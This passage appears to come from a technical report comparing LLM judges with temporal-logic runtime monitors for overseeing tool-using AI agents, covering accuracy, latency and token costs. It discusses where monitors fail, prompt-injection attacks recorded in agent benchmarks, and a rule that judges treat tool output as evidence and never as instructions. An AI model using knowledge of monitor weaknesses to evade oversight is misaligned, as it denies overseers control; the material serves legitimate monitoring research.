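The strongest models in the TRAC experiments, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the points at which they failed are poor estimates of where current models would fail. The same caution applies to an often-quoted result from TRAIL, a benchmark for finding errors in agents' logs, on which the best model scored only about 11%. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) still cites this result as evidence against LLM judges. GPT-5.6 Sol remained steady when Weng and colleagues reordered a policy, which is one sign of improvement.

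Giving a judge tools could help more than using a better model. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes a comparison on coding tasks in which an agent that could inspect intermediate work and use tools disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary LLM judge that saw only the final output. The difference therefore reflects the extra evidence as well as the tools.

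The TRAC experiments gave the judges no tools, and Alamdari and colleagues leave monitors written by language models to future work. A judge that can write code could check Rule A in a few lines, because the check needs only one bit of memory. But that program would be a monitor, so it would still need labels for *pay* and *ship*, and the model could still misunderstand the rule when writing the code. If such judges succeeded, that would be evidence against asking a model to reason through a long log unaided, not against monitoring.

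It would, however, weaken the case for temporal logic in particular. Ordinary code can check any single rule that an LTL monitor can. A formula's advantage is its exact, public meaning, which lets people check it for conflicts with other rules and run it in different tools. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the monitor MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon and the independently developed DejaVu checked the same rules against 483 recorded attacks, and all three flagged the same 347.

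### Time and tokens

A live check has to finish before the agent can act. *StateMirror* (2026) compares LLM judges with a program that inspects a coding agent's workspace to find tool calls based on things that don't exist. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines fast checks of where data came from with an LLM judge for the remaining cases. The table lists their timings alongside those for the NEXUS monitor.

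| Source | Check without a language model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| *StateMirror* | 1.5 ms per action (median) | 14.5 to 17.7 s per action (medians) |
| *NEXUS* | 0.2 ms per decision (median) | about 1.2 s per decision |
| *Agent-Sentry* | under 10 ms per run | 1.2 s per call (average) |

The middle column is reasonably accurate for a temporal monitor only if a parser supplies the labels. If a language model labels every step, the monitor also has to wait for a model call each time and loses most of its speed advantage.

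The amount of text a judge processes also matters. The judges in *StateMirror* used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action. In *MCAIR* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge used 1,160 tokens per episode when it read only the final answer and 4,960 when it read the whole run.

Whether a judge or a labeller processes fewer tokens depends on when the check runs. Suppose a dialogue has 40 steps of 100 tokens each, and the instructions take 500 tokens.

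| Method | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the finished log once | 1 | 4,500 |
| Labeller reads only the current step, at every step | 40 | 24,000 |
| Judge rereads the log so far at every step | 40 | 102,000 |
| Parser labels the tool calls | 0 | 0 |

For an audit, asking a language model for a single judgement uses the fewest tokens. In live operation, the labeller uses less than a quarter of the judge's tokens, but only if it doesn't need the dialogue history. A labeller that rereads the whole dialogue uses as many tokens as the judge. The monitor can still save money if a small model labels well enough, as one did in the TRAC experiment.

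Calling the judge only for doubtful cases also saves time. *Agent-Sentry* sent 3.1% of its decisions about actions to the judge, which kept the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run. Judging every action would have taken 2.4 seconds.

### Rules that suit a judge

The events in the TRAC environments were clearly defined. For a rule about warmth or overall helpfulness, the main difficulty is assigning the label, and once a model has done that, temporal logic often adds nothing.

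*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to judge how well coding agents verified their own work. A temporal-logic formula could require an agent to run tests before it finishes, but it couldn't determine whether the tests were any good. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 independently examined which checks an agent had actually run, what those checks covered and how the agent used the results. An adjudicator then reviewed the evidence and the three sets of labels, with instructions not to settle disagreements by majority vote.

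Human reviewers also find such work hard. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews whole runs by coding agents, reports that in informal trials an LLM judge seemed to agree with the human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

A judge can also notice problems that nobody listed in advance, such as the transfer of a deaf customer to a telephone line.

Incomplete logs are another reason to consider a judge. The runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, contain no record of users' approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied general rules such as "no transfer without approval" to these runs, and the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. A judge given the user's request could detect that the user had asked for the transfer. The company could also record approvals, which would make the monitor's rule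 work as intended.

Many companies will need both monitors and judges. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes automated tests for agents written in Java, keeps coded checks for policies and sequences of actions. It proposes a judge for paraphrased fabrications, unsupported summaries and disclosures whose acceptability depends on context. The judge would only give advice at first, and developers would compare its verdicts with human labels before letting it block a release. The judge should treat text from tools as evidence and never as instructions, because an attacker could plant a message to it in the log. A language model used as a labeller needs the same protection.

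Tests of a judge should include many compliant examples. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of instructions that apply over many turns, tested four judges on answers written either to follow or to break an instruction. All four were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. A shop that wants a model to judge courtesy should therefore measure how often the model objects to conversations that the staff consider polite.
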